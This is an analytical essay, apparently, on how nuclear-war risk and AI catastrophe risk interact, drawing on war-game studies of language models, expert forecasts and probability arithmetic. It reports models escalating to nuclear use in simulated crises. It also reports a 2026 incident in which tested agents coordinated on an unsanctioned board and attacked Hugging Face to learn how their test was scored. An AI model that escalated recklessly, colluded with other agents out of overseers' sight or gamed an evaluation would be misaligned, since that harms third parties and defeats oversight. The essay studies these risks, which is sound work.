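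Speed makes the problem worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that shorter decision times leave less time for a hotline call. They also concede that AI might give more reliable advice than people do, in which case it would reduce the nuclear risk. For example, a system that recognised sunlight on clouds would not have raised the false alarm that Petrov had to judge in 1983.

One way to weaken the link is to give leaders more time to decide, whatever system produces the warning. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) recommends that governments stop planning to launch on warning, that is, before enemy missiles have landed. It also estimates that if someone develops AGI by 2070, the chance of a resulting existential catastrophe is about 12 per cent. Roughly half of that risk comes from routes other than loss of control, including nuclear wars and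 pandemics that AI makes more likely or worse. The estimate is a reason to take the link seriously, but it does not measure the link's strength, because it does not separate nuclear war from the other routes and most of its inputs are guesses.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Several researchers have asked language models to play national leaders or advise them. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues let five models run invented countries. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and some began arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. One of the five was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Its stated reason for using nuclear weapons was "We have it! Let's use it," as quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*.

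Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested more capable models in a more elaborate game. In each game, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash led each of two nuclear-armed superpowers, loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. The scenarios involved tests of an alliance, competition for resources, threats to a regime's survival or fear of a first strike. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intention. Both sides then secretly and simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew about the accident.

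At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Share of each model's games | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Went as far as threatening strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

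All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in GPT-5.2's two cases an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 won none of its games that had no fixed end, and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of them. When it knew that a game would end on a certain turn, it used the weapons every time and won three-quarters of its games. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Even so, a test in which a model seems peaceful may be a poor guide to what it would do under time pressure.

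Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a simpler test on a much larger scale. Eight models chose from fixed lists of options in variations of 151 scenarios, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose to use them in less than 2 per cent.

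These results are less contradictory than they look. Games in Payne's study averaged about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one. So roughly half of the gap could come from counting games instead of answers. The game's design probably explains much of the rest. Playing to win was consistent with the instructions, because the game rewarded territory and declared a winner even after nuclear strikes, and some scenarios included a warning that the players' opportunity might not return.

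The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the options. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser that changes its recommendation this much when given identical facts would be a poor guide in a crisis. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

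None of this shows how a real commander would behave. Neither study had people play the same scenarios, and *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons with human decisions are scarce. In one such comparison, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but also that people may be less restrained than their short record implies. A researcher who builds on Payne's work writes in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that the simulations offer only limited insight into real escalation.

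The experiments are more useful as evidence about advice. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios, but he added that people already use such models to support decisions. A bad recommendation could start a war only if an officer believed it and a leader acted on it, and the experiments covered only the recommendation. The findings also apply only to the model versions tested, which newer ones have since replaced.

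### After a nuclear war

A nuclear war between the United States and China would probably set AI back by years. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and many of them are in Taiwan, where such a war could well begin. Factories that survived would still need electricity, foreign machinery and customers.

If a nuclear war delayed AI, the AI built afterwards would not necessarily be safer. Extra time helps if researchers use it to learn how to control AI, but a war would interrupt that work too. The survivors would still have many scientific papers and perhaps copies of trained models, so they might recover the ability to build dangerous AI before they rebuilt the institutions to restrain it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, expects a great-power war to make cooperation on AI harder and technological competition fiercer. He also worries that people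 suffering badly from climate change might be desperate enough to try risky technologies. People rebuilding after a nuclear war would have even more reason to take that risk.

A smaller nuclear war could be worse for AI safety than a larger one because it could leave AI development able to continue. If India and Pakistan fought a nuclear war, the chip factories would survive, and AI development might continue in a more frightened world. The shock might also persuade governments to build strong institutions, but the destruction of Hiroshima did not persuade them to accept the Baruch Plan a year later.

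### How each technology can make the other safer

Nuclear weapons might prevent one kind of AI catastrophe, in which a state uses a lead in AI to dominate all others. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that even a state with a huge lead could not fully impose its will on a rival that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fearon gives North Korea as an example. The United States has a vastly larger economy and thousands more warheads, but it can neither invade safely nor make North Korea give up its bombs. He compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one.

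Abolishing nuclear weapons could therefore end the danger of nuclear war while leaving states more exposed to a rival's AI. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that deterrence fails in a race to AGI. Waiting helps to keep the peace in a nuclear standoff, but in the paper's model of the AI race it does not make a catastrophe any less likely, and the loser cannot retaliate because the winner dominates it completely. Fearon disputes this assumption of complete dominance.

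Even in his view, deterrence works only against governments. It does not protect against an AI system that has escaped control, which may have no cities to threaten, or against a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen.

AI could in turn make nuclear war less likely. It might help inspectors search satellite images for undeclared launchers, or help leaders check a warning and see how a move would look to the other side. But a system able to count mobile launchers for a treaty could also find them for an attack. Inspectors would want occasional counts and an attacker would need constant tracking, so an agreement might permit counting but not tracking, though the technology would be much the same. Fearon mentions another possible benefit, which is that if both sides feared that the other had secretly got into their computers, neither could be confident that a complicated attack would work.

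### Does delaying AI prolong the nuclear danger?

McAleese distinguishes state risks from step risks. Nuclear war is a state risk, because the danger builds up for as long as the world remains vulnerable. Superintelligence is a step risk, because most of the danger comes when somebody first builds it. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might be able to prevent nuclear war from then on. Delaying superintelligence by a year therefore gives researchers more time to make it safe, but also exposes the world to another year of nuclear danger.

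On his figures, delay is clearly better. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that about fifty years of research could bring this close to zero, removing about one percentage point of risk a year. Using Ord's estimates, he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe through nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century. Adding environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural disasters brings the risk that builds up during a delay to about 0.003 per cent a year. Delay would therefore remove roughly 300 times as much risk as it added.

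The answer changes if one also counts nuclear wars that humanity would survive. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war with worldwide effects has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening each year and would be as bad as an AI catastrophe. The first year of delay then removes only twice as much risk as it adds. If each year of research removes 2 per cent of the remaining AI risk, instead of a fixed percentage point, the two effects balance after about 34 years, when AI risk has fallen to 25 per cent. If the AI catastrophe were ten times as bad as the war, they would balance after nearly 150 years.

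Safety research also has to continue during the delay. McAleese warns that chips might become so cheap during a long pause that many more teams, including careless ones, could build a superintelligence afterwards. The risks from other technologies could be a stronger reason to hurry. He uses Ord's estimates to put the combined existential risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies at about 8 per cent this century, close to the 10 per cent for AI. If an aligned superintelligence could remove most of that risk, a long delay might do more harm than good.

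The case for hurrying to build advanced AI also depends on the AI ending the danger of nuclear war. Governments might refuse to disarm on its advice, and disarming them by force would be the takeover their weapons were meant to prevent. Hurrying could also make nuclear war more likely before the AI is finished, because a country might attack a rival that was close to succeeding.

### When one catastrophe rules out the other

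Human extinction from one cause rules out later extinction from the other. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that nuclear war ends humanity before anyone builds a superintelligence, and a 10 per cent chance that a superintelligence ends humanity if people survive to build one. The overall chance of extinction through AI is then 9.8 per cent. The chance of both extinctions happening is zero, whereas it would be about 0.2 per cent if they were independent. Removing the nuclear risk would raise the chance of extinction through AI to 10 per cent, even though the technology would be no more dangerous.

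An AI catastrophe is more likely to rule out a later nuclear war than the other way around. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could still build AI. A loss of control of AI that ended in human extinction would rule out any later nuclear war, and so might a permanent tyranny that used AI to control every nuclear arsenal.

Two dangers can also rule each other out in the sense that at most one of them is real. Miller's *When two existential risks are better than one* studies such a pair, unfriendly AI and the great filter. The great filter is whatever stops nearly all life from developing into civilisations that spread through space, which would explain why astronomers see no sign of any. If it lies ahead of humans, it will probably stop them too. Unfriendly AI is a poor candidate for the filter, because an AI that destroyed its makers might spread through space itself and be as visible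 as a civilisation would be. A different filter that destroyed humanity first would leave nobody to build the AI.

Miller finds that humanity should possibly be more optimistic if it has convincing evidence for both dangers than if it has such evidence for only one. A simple example, with illustrative figures, shows how this could happen. Imagine 1,000 worlds, of which 100 face the filter, 100 face unfriendly AI and 800 face neither. In half of each group, the scientists' methods are sound and raise an alarm only about a danger that is real. In the other half the methods are worthless, and each alarm sounds or stays silent at random:

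| Alarms | Worlds with sound methods | Worlds with worthless methods | Share of these worlds in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter only** | 50, all in danger | 125, of which 25 in danger | 43% |
| **AI only** | 50, all in danger | 125, of which 25 in danger | 43% |
| **Both** | 0 | 125, of which 25 in danger | 20% |
| **Neither** | 400, none in danger | 125, of which 25 in danger | 5% |

The two dangers cannot both be real, so two alarms prove the methods worthless. The scientists should then go back to the 20 per cent they would have assumed without evidence.

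The same reasoning would be a mistake for nuclear war and AI, because nobody knows that at most one of them is dangerous. Learning that leaders are reckless would raise the estimated risk of both. There is a closer parallel within AI risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence that AI is unlikely to escape control might raise the probability of catastrophic misuse, because an obedient system is more useful to a tyrant.

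The direct links therefore differ in direction as well as in how much evidence supports them. In the table, a plus sign means that the link raises the other risk and a minus sign that it lowers it:

| Link | Sign | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds submarines and mobile launchers | + nuclear risk | Disputed. Countermeasures exist but may come too slowly |
| AI shapes warnings and advice, and speeds up decisions | + nuclear risk | Moderate that models give unstable advice, weak that leaders would follow it |
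| Fear of a rival's AI project provokes an attack | + nuclear risk | Weak. It rests on theory and exercises |
| Nuclear war leaves governments hostile and in a hurry | + AI risk | Weak. It is plausible but has no precedent |
| Nuclear war destroys chip factories | − AI risk for a time | Strong for the delay, very weak for any lasting gain in safety |
| Nuclear deterrence limits domination through AI | − AI risk | Moderate for domination by a state, none for loss of control |
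| AI improves verification and crisis management | − nuclear risk | Weak. The same tools could help an attacker |
| Safe superintelligence ends the exposure to nuclear war | − nuclear risk | Speculative |
| Extinction through one catastrophe rules out the other | − either risk | Certain as logic, but nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction |

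## How much of each risk is shared, and how far the two are correlated

In 2020 Toby Ord estimated the total chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 6. He put the chance from AI at 1 in 10 and from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. He explained in an 80,000 Hours interview that he based the AI figure on about a 50 per cent chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80 per cent chance that humanity would stay in charge of its future if they did.

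Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* questions whether anyone can be that precise. It also notes that Ord never says exactly what his AI figure covers. He writes mostly about systems that seize control, but the figure might also include misuse, or nuclear wars that AI helped start.

Many people distrust any numerical estimate of such risks. In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Harford (2026) quotes him in *The problem with P(doom)* and likens such estimates to making up a number because the question is too complicated to hold in one's head. But verbal estimates can mislead too. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30 per cent chance of success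 but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took as encouragement (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*).

### The size of each risk

Most surveys cover events less final than Ord's. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause one by 2100, and a 10 per cent chance of one from any cause. The median answers from four leading AI models were about twice as high. One AI model has matched the best human forecasters on the institute's benchmark, but nobody can check how well either predicts catastrophes that have never happened.

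Williams and colleagues asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The specialists disagreed widely, and the middle half of their answers ran from 1 to 18.5 per cent. Williams and colleagues also list the results of a 2022 tournament in which forecasters considered a nuclear war that killed at least a tenth of humanity. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the existential risk from nuclear weapons at a tenth of Ord's figure.

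| Event | Cause | Probability | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existential catastrophe within a century** | AI | 10% | Ord |
| | Nuclear war | 0.1% | Ord |
| | Nuclear war | 0.01% | 80,000 Hours |
| **Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100** | AI | 5% | AI experts, 2026 |
| | AI | 12.3% | Four AI models, 2026 |
| | Nuclear war | 8% | Experts, 2022 |
| | Nuclear war | 4% | Superforecasters, 2022 |
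| **More than 10 million deaths by 2045** | Nuclear war | 5% | Nuclear specialists, 2024 |
| | Nuclear war | 1% | Superforecasters, 2024 |

Ord estimates that AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. But the two are about equally likely to kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who cares mainly about extinction will therefore judge a shared cause almost entirely by its effect on AI risk, while someone who cares about any enormous loss of life has to consider both risks.

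### What great-power war contributes

Ord thinks that ruling out war between great powers for a century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, or roughly 1.7 percentage points. Nuclear war contributes only 0.1 of a point to his total, so nearly all of this reduction must come from other dangers. On his figures, great-power war could account for all of the nuclear risk but at most about 17 per cent of the AI risk, even if the whole reduction came from AI.

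He gave two reasons for his estimate of a tenth: without war, states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. But the absence of war doesn't guarantee either, since the Cold War superpowers never fought each other yet built tens of thousands of warheads. He was probably also imagining better relations, in which case his figure already includes some of the effect of rivalry.

*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, which Stephen Clare posted online as poppinfresh (2022), contains the most detailed model. He estimates a 35 per cent chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers before 2100, and a 1 to 2 per cent chance that such a war leads to an existential disaster. Over 99 per cent of the risk in his model comes from weapons that nobody has invented yet. He thinks a civilisation-ending nuclear winter is unlikely, and puts the chance that the victor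 of a war imposes a permanent tyranny at about 1 in 10,000.

For future weapons, Clare estimates a chain of probabilities with and without a war. He thinks it more likely than not that someone will invent a transformative military technology. If that happens, his ranges are these:

| | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone uses the new weapons** | 5–30% | 30–70% |
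| **Their use causes an existential catastrophe** | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |
| **Both, at the midpoints of the ranges** | 1.3% | 6.4% |

At the midpoints, a disaster is about five times as likely with a war as without one. With a 35 per cent chance of war, the average risk is 3.1 per cent. Ruling out war would lower it to 1.3 per cent, so about 57 per cent of the risk would be attributable to war. These results are fragile. Taking the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the top of such wide ranges, makes a disaster about eleven times as likely with a war. Clare expects more research to change some of his figures tenfold.

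The factor of five applies to Clare's whole category of new military technology, which ranges from engineered pathogens to antimatter weapons, and he calls AI's part in it a key open question. The category also leaves out much of what people fear from AI, such as a commercial system that escapes its makers' control, which would not be a weapon and need not be deployed in a war. That may be why war accounts for such a large share of the risk in Clare's model but can account for only a small share of AI risk on Ord's figures.

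The 80,000 Hours profile gives a wider range, a 0.05 to 2 per cent chance that war seriously damages humanity's long-term future this century. The lower figure starts from a 0.01 per cent existential risk from nuclear war, half of which (0.005 per cent) might come through a major conflict. The profile assumes that conventional war, biological weapons, AI and unknown future weapons each add the same amount. It then doubles the total of 0.025 per cent to allow for wars that humanity survives but that permanently worsen its prospects. The AI component is therefore based on the nuclear one rather than estimated separately.

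The upper figure starts from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's statistical study of wars since 1816, which implies that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing extinction. Fifty wars in a century would bring the risk to about 1.5 per cent. The profile treats this as too high, because an extinction-level war would have to be more than a hundred times the size of the Second World War, so it lowers the figure to 1 per cent and then doubles it. Since the profile also borrows from Clare's model, its rough agreement with his estimate is not independent confirmation.

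Both estimates cover only the effect of war, so they omit international tension that never leads to war. Clare thinks tension could hinder cooperation and speed up dangerous technologies, but might also bring more varied policies and better defences. He was too unsure of the balance to put a number on it. The 80,000 Hours range also excludes the chance that a breakdown in cooperation leads someone to deploy a dangerous AI system by accident. The estimates therefore leave out an AI race in peacetime, which is the main way rivalry is supposed to raise the risk of losing control of AI.

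### Which rivalries could lead to nuclear war

The evidence on nuclear risk is better because Williams and colleagues asked experts to suppose that a nuclear catastrophe had happened by 2045 and estimate how likely each of several conflicts was to have been its main cause. Among experts who had not chosen to answer detailed questions about a given conflict, the median answers were 20 per cent for Russia and NATO, 20 for the Korean peninsula, 15 for India and Pakistan, and 10 for China and the United States. The figures were similar or slightly higher among those who had. Wars that start between great powers would therefore account for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the risk, although adding medians gives only an approximate total.

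The experts also said how their forecasts would change if certain events happened before 2030. The last column follows from the other two, because a forecaster's estimates with and without an event have to average out to the overall forecast:

| Event before 2030 | Median probability | Risk of nuclear catastrophe if it happens | Fall in the risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China invades Taiwan** | 25% | 2.3 times as high | 43% |
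| **Russia and the United States fight, with 500 deaths** | 5% | 3.1 times as high | 11% |
| **India and Pakistan fight, with 500 deaths** | 20% | 1.4 times as high | 10% |
| **Iran acquires nuclear weapons** | 25% | 1.5 times as high | 17% |

An invasion of Taiwan matters most here because it combines a large effect with a high probability. But the calculation mixes medians from different groups, and only 36 experts answered about Taiwan.

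These falls also don't measure how much of the risk each factor causes. Williams and colleagues point out that an event can change a forecast without changing the risk. For example, an arms control treaty might make someone more optimistic only because it showed that relations had already improved. Similarly, news that China had not invaded Taiwan by 2030 would be reassuring partly because of what it revealed about Chinese and American leaders. Physically preventing an invasion while their hostility continued might reduce the risk by less than 43 per cent.

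### Causes that the two risks do not share

The technical difficulty of alignment may be the largest cause of AI risk that nuclear risk does not share. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes Anthropic as admitting that nobody yet knows how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. Friendly relations between the United States and China would give researchers more time to solve this problem but would not solve it. Anthropic also warned that competition might lead "corporations or nations" to deploy untrustworthy systems. Of the two kinds of competition, only that between nations has much to do with nuclear war.

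An incident in July 2026 shows that AI can fail badly without any crisis between states. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the company was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored. No government had ordered the attack or felt threatened by another. The harm was far short of a catastrophe. Competition could still have played a part, since a less hurried company might have isolated its agents better, but the agents' apparent motive did not depend on relations between the great powers.

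Nuclear risk also has causes that it doesn't share with AI risk. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week. Faulty sensors don't make AI more dangerous, so improving them would be separate from addressing the shared causes. Better relations would still make the remaining false alarms less dangerous, because leaders would be less ready to believe them.

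India and Pakistan could likewise fight a nuclear war over Kashmir even if the United States, China and Russia were on excellent terms. But great-power rivalry may affect the risk of such a war. Kempkey and colleagues write that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time, with the United States closer to India and China closer to Pakistan. A patron could restrain its partner in a crisis or be drawn into the war. Part of the regional risk therefore comes from great-power rivalry, and nobody has estimated how large that part is.

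### Why the shares don't add up

If every nuclear catastrophe required both rivalry and a crisis, removing either would prevent them all. Each cause would therefore account for 100 per cent of the risk, and the two shares would add up to 200 per cent. If weak institutions were also necessary, the total would be 300 per cent.

Real causes are likely to be more mixed. Of 100 hypothetical nuclear catastrophes, 50 might need both rivalry and a crisis, 20 only rivalry, 10 only a crisis and 20 neither. Ending rivalry would then prevent 70, and preventing crises would prevent 60. Doing both would prevent 80 rather than 130, because the 50 that need both are counted in each total.

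The shares of risk attributed to separate causes can also add up to less than the share that removing all of them would prevent. Imagine 100 AI catastrophes, of which 10 happen only because states are rivals and 20 only because companies compete. In another 30, either kind of competition alone would have caused enough haste, and the last 40 would have happened anyway. Ending the rivalry between states would prevent only 10, and ending commercial competition only 20, but ending both would prevent 60. A small share for great-power rivalry could therefore mean that companies would keep up the pace by themselves, not that rivalry hardly matters to AI risk. In that case, better relations between states would be far more useful in combination with regulation.

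Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters how much six policies, including a secure communications network for use in crises, would reduce nuclear risk. The median expert's estimates for the individual policies ranged from 9 to 25 per cent and added up to 94 per cent. If each policy removed its percentage of whatever risk the others had left, all six together would remove about 65 per cent. The median expert expected only 50 per cent, which suggests that the policies' effects partly overlap. The superforecasters' answers don't show this pattern, since their estimates for the individual policies added up to 43 per cent and they expected 42 per cent from all six together.

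Kempkey and colleagues faced the same problem in tracing how wars other than those between great powers could lead to catastrophe. They considered three outcomes: a great-power war, mass-casualty terrorism and loss of control of AI. Five variables kept recurring:

- how reliable the available information is
- how little time leaders have to decide
- how threatened the great powers feel
- how widely AI capabilities have spread
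- how far international norms have eroded

Three of these closely resemble crisis instability, rivalry and weak institutions. The spread of AI capabilities and the quality of information do not, so a list of shared causes that covers only politics may be too short. If anyone can download a dangerous model, good relations between two presidents offer limited protection.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that recurring variables deserve priority because changing one affects several dangers at once. But they did not model how the dangers interact, and they warn that this could distort the total in either direction. Treating the dangers separately understates the total if one makes another worse, while adding them up may count the same catastrophe more than once if the spread of AI drives several of them.

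A variable can appear in many places on a diagram and have little effect in any of them. Kempkey and colleagues judge only whether each variable raises or lowers a risk, not by how much, and they do not estimate the risk of great-power war, so the five variables are best read as a list of what to measure next. They consider the effect of smaller wars on loss of control the most speculative part of their argument. An army in trouble might rush to deploy an untested system, or a government that had lost its officials might let AI do their jobs, but either would matter only if the AI were capable enough to be dangerous.

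### Three meanings of correlation

A claim that nuclear risk and AI risk are correlated can mean that the catastrophes tend to happen together, that the levels of risk rise and fall together, or that people who worry about one also worry about the other. These are very different claims. As an illustration, suppose the coming century is equally likely to be tense or calm, and that tension raises both risks:

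| | Tense century | Calm century | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI catastrophe** | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| **Nuclear catastrophe** | 0.18% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| **Both, if nothing else links them** | 0.0216% | 0.0016% | 0.0116% |

A strong shared cause can leave the two catastrophes almost independent. In this example, the levels of risk are perfectly correlated, since both are high in a tense century and low in a calm one, and nuclear catastrophe is nine times as likely in the tense century. Yet the probability of both catastrophes is 0.0116 per cent, only slightly above the 0.01 per cent that independence would give. After a nuclear catastrophe, the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 11.6 per cent instead of 10.

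There is some evidence that the two levels of risk move together. In 2026 the Bulletin's board blamed the same rivalry for worsening both dangers, which is plausible given how rivalry works. But nobody measures either risk from year to year, and AI risk might rise even in a period of good relations because the technology had improved.

The best-documented correlation is between people's estimates of the risks, but it is the least informative about the risks themselves. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that forecasters who expect a biological catastrophe are also more likely to expect one from AI or nuclear weapons. The same pattern holds for dangers that seem unrelated, which the paper interprets as a sign of general optimism or pessimism. That outlook could make people's estimates correlate even if the risks were independent.

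Some of the correlation between forecasters' estimates of the two risks may be reasonable. A forecaster who thinks leaders are reckless has grounds for raising both estimates. But if all forecasters agreed about leaders, this source of correlation would not appear in a survey, even though recklessness still linked the two risks. A survey can therefore show a correlation when the risks themselves are uncorrelated, or fail to show one that exists.

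### Has anyone forecast the two together?

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of the probability of an AI catastrophe given a nuclear one, or the reverse. Either would be enough to calculate j from the separate probabilities. 80,000 Hours reports that in March 2023 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gave an 11 per cent chance of a global thermonuclear war by 2070, but that forecast did not cover AI catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project with Metaculus on when and how nuclear-armed states might bring AI into their command systems. That project concerns a direct link between AI and nuclear war rather than the probability that both catastrophes occur.

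The closest evidence on the correlation is a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Experts considered two scenarios for 2030, one of slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which it can match the best people at mental and physical tasks. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress. With rapid progress, they put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15 per cent, which leaves about 5 per cent for catastrophes without AI. With slow progress, they attributed about 30 per cent of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of about 7 per cent and again leaves about 5 per cent for catastrophes without AI.

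Faster AI progress therefore seems to raise the experts' estimate of AI risk fivefold while hardly changing their estimate of other risks. The survey would count a nuclear war caused by AI as AI risk, so the experts could expect many such wars without raising their estimate of the other risks. The survey therefore can't show whether they see little connection between AI and nuclear war. Some wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought that the main dangers outside AI would remain substantial by themselves.

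Better questions would not be hard to write. The Forecasting Research Institute has already tried out conditional trees, its method of generating forecasting questions, on AI risk. It could ask the same people how likely an AI catastrophe would be if the United States and China fight a war, if they remain hostile but at peace, and if they reach a lasting settlement. The difference between the answers for hostility and settlement would be the first direct evidence of how much experts think peacetime rivalry affects AI risk. As with Taiwan, forecasters would need to be told to imagine changing only the relationship, or their answers would also reflect whatever had made a settlement possible.

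### The ceiling on the coefficient

Statisticians usually express correlation as a coefficient that runs from −1 to 1. For two events with probabilities *p* and *q*, it is

(*j* − *pq*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)).

With rare events, the coefficient can be close to zero even when the connection is as strong as possible. On Ord's figures, *p* is 0.1 for AI and *q* is 0.001 for nuclear war. The joint probability cannot exceed the smaller of the two, so *j* is at most 0.001, its value if every nuclear catastrophe came with an AI catastrophe. The numerator is then 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009 and the denominator is about 0.0095, giving a coefficient of about 0.095. It can't be higher because 99 of every 100 AI catastrophes would still happen without a nuclear one. If the two never happened together, the coefficient would be about −0.011.

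In the example of the tense and calm centuries, ending the tension would remove a fifth of the AI risk and four-fifths of the nuclear risk, even though the correlation coefficient is only 0.0017. Anyone used to correlations like the one between height and weight would wrongly dismiss a number this small.

The highest possible coefficient also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. For events that kill a tenth of humanity, the experts' figures of 5 per cent for AI and 8 per cent for nuclear war would allow a coefficient of up to 0.78. If tension raised and lowered these larger risks in the same proportions as before, the coefficient would be 0.011, more than six times as high as on Ord's figures, even though the shared cause would be no stronger. The ratio of *j* to *pq* is a more useful comparison. It is 1.16 in both cases, which means that the two catastrophes coincide 16 per cent more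 often than they would if they were independent.

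## How correlation changes total risk and the value of removing one risk

Whether a positive correlation between two catastrophes matters depends on how bad it would be to suffer both. Suppose a student has a 10 per cent chance of failing each of two exams. If the results are independent, he has a 19 per cent chance of failing at least one. If a sleepless night would make him fail both, and he would otherwise pass both, the chance is 10 per cent. If a single failure would lose him his degree, he is better off when the failures coincide. If each failure only meant a resit fee, he would expect to pay the same amount either way.

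### Three kinds of loss

Let *a* be the probability of an AI catastrophe, *n* the probability of a nuclear one and *j* the probability of both. An AI catastrophe then happens alone with probability *a* − *j*, and a nuclear catastrophe happens alone with probability *n* − *j*. If L(A), L(N) and L(both) are the losses from an AI catastrophe alone, a nuclear catastrophe alone and both together, the expected loss is

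(*a* − *j*) × L(A) + (*n* − *j*) × L(N) + *j* × L(both).

Collecting the terms that contain *j* gives

expected loss = *a* × L(A) + *n* × L(N) + *j* × [L(both) − L(A) − L(N)].

If *a* and *n* are fixed, correlation can change only the last term. Its effect depends on whether suffering both catastrophes is worse than, equal to or less bad than the sum of their separate harms.

Losses add if the second catastrophe does as much harm as it would have done alone. The bracket is then zero, so correlation doesn't change the expected loss. It does make both two catastrophes and none more likely, which may matter to someone averse to risk. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) derives conditions under which more correlation makes a situation more catastrophic. Losses are unlikely to add exactly, because the second catastrophe can't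 kill people who died in the first. If each catastrophe killed a random tenth of humanity, the two together would kill 19 per cent rather than 20.

A once-only loss is so complete that a second catastrophe adds nothing to it. If L(A), L(N) and L(both) all equal L, the bracket is −L, and the expected loss is L × (*a* + *n* − *j*). The expression in parentheses is the total risk, the probability that at least one catastrophe happens. For given *a* and *n*, positive correlation lowers this risk, as it does for the student who needs to pass both exams.

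Losses compound if the world could recover from either catastrophe but not from both. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish a worldwide disaster from an existential one partly by whether people could still restore what a viable future requires. They point out that simultaneous shocks can do more damage than separate ones if they weaken the capacity to respond. A nuclear war, for example, would destroy many of the hospitals and laboratories needed to fight a pathogen designed with AI.

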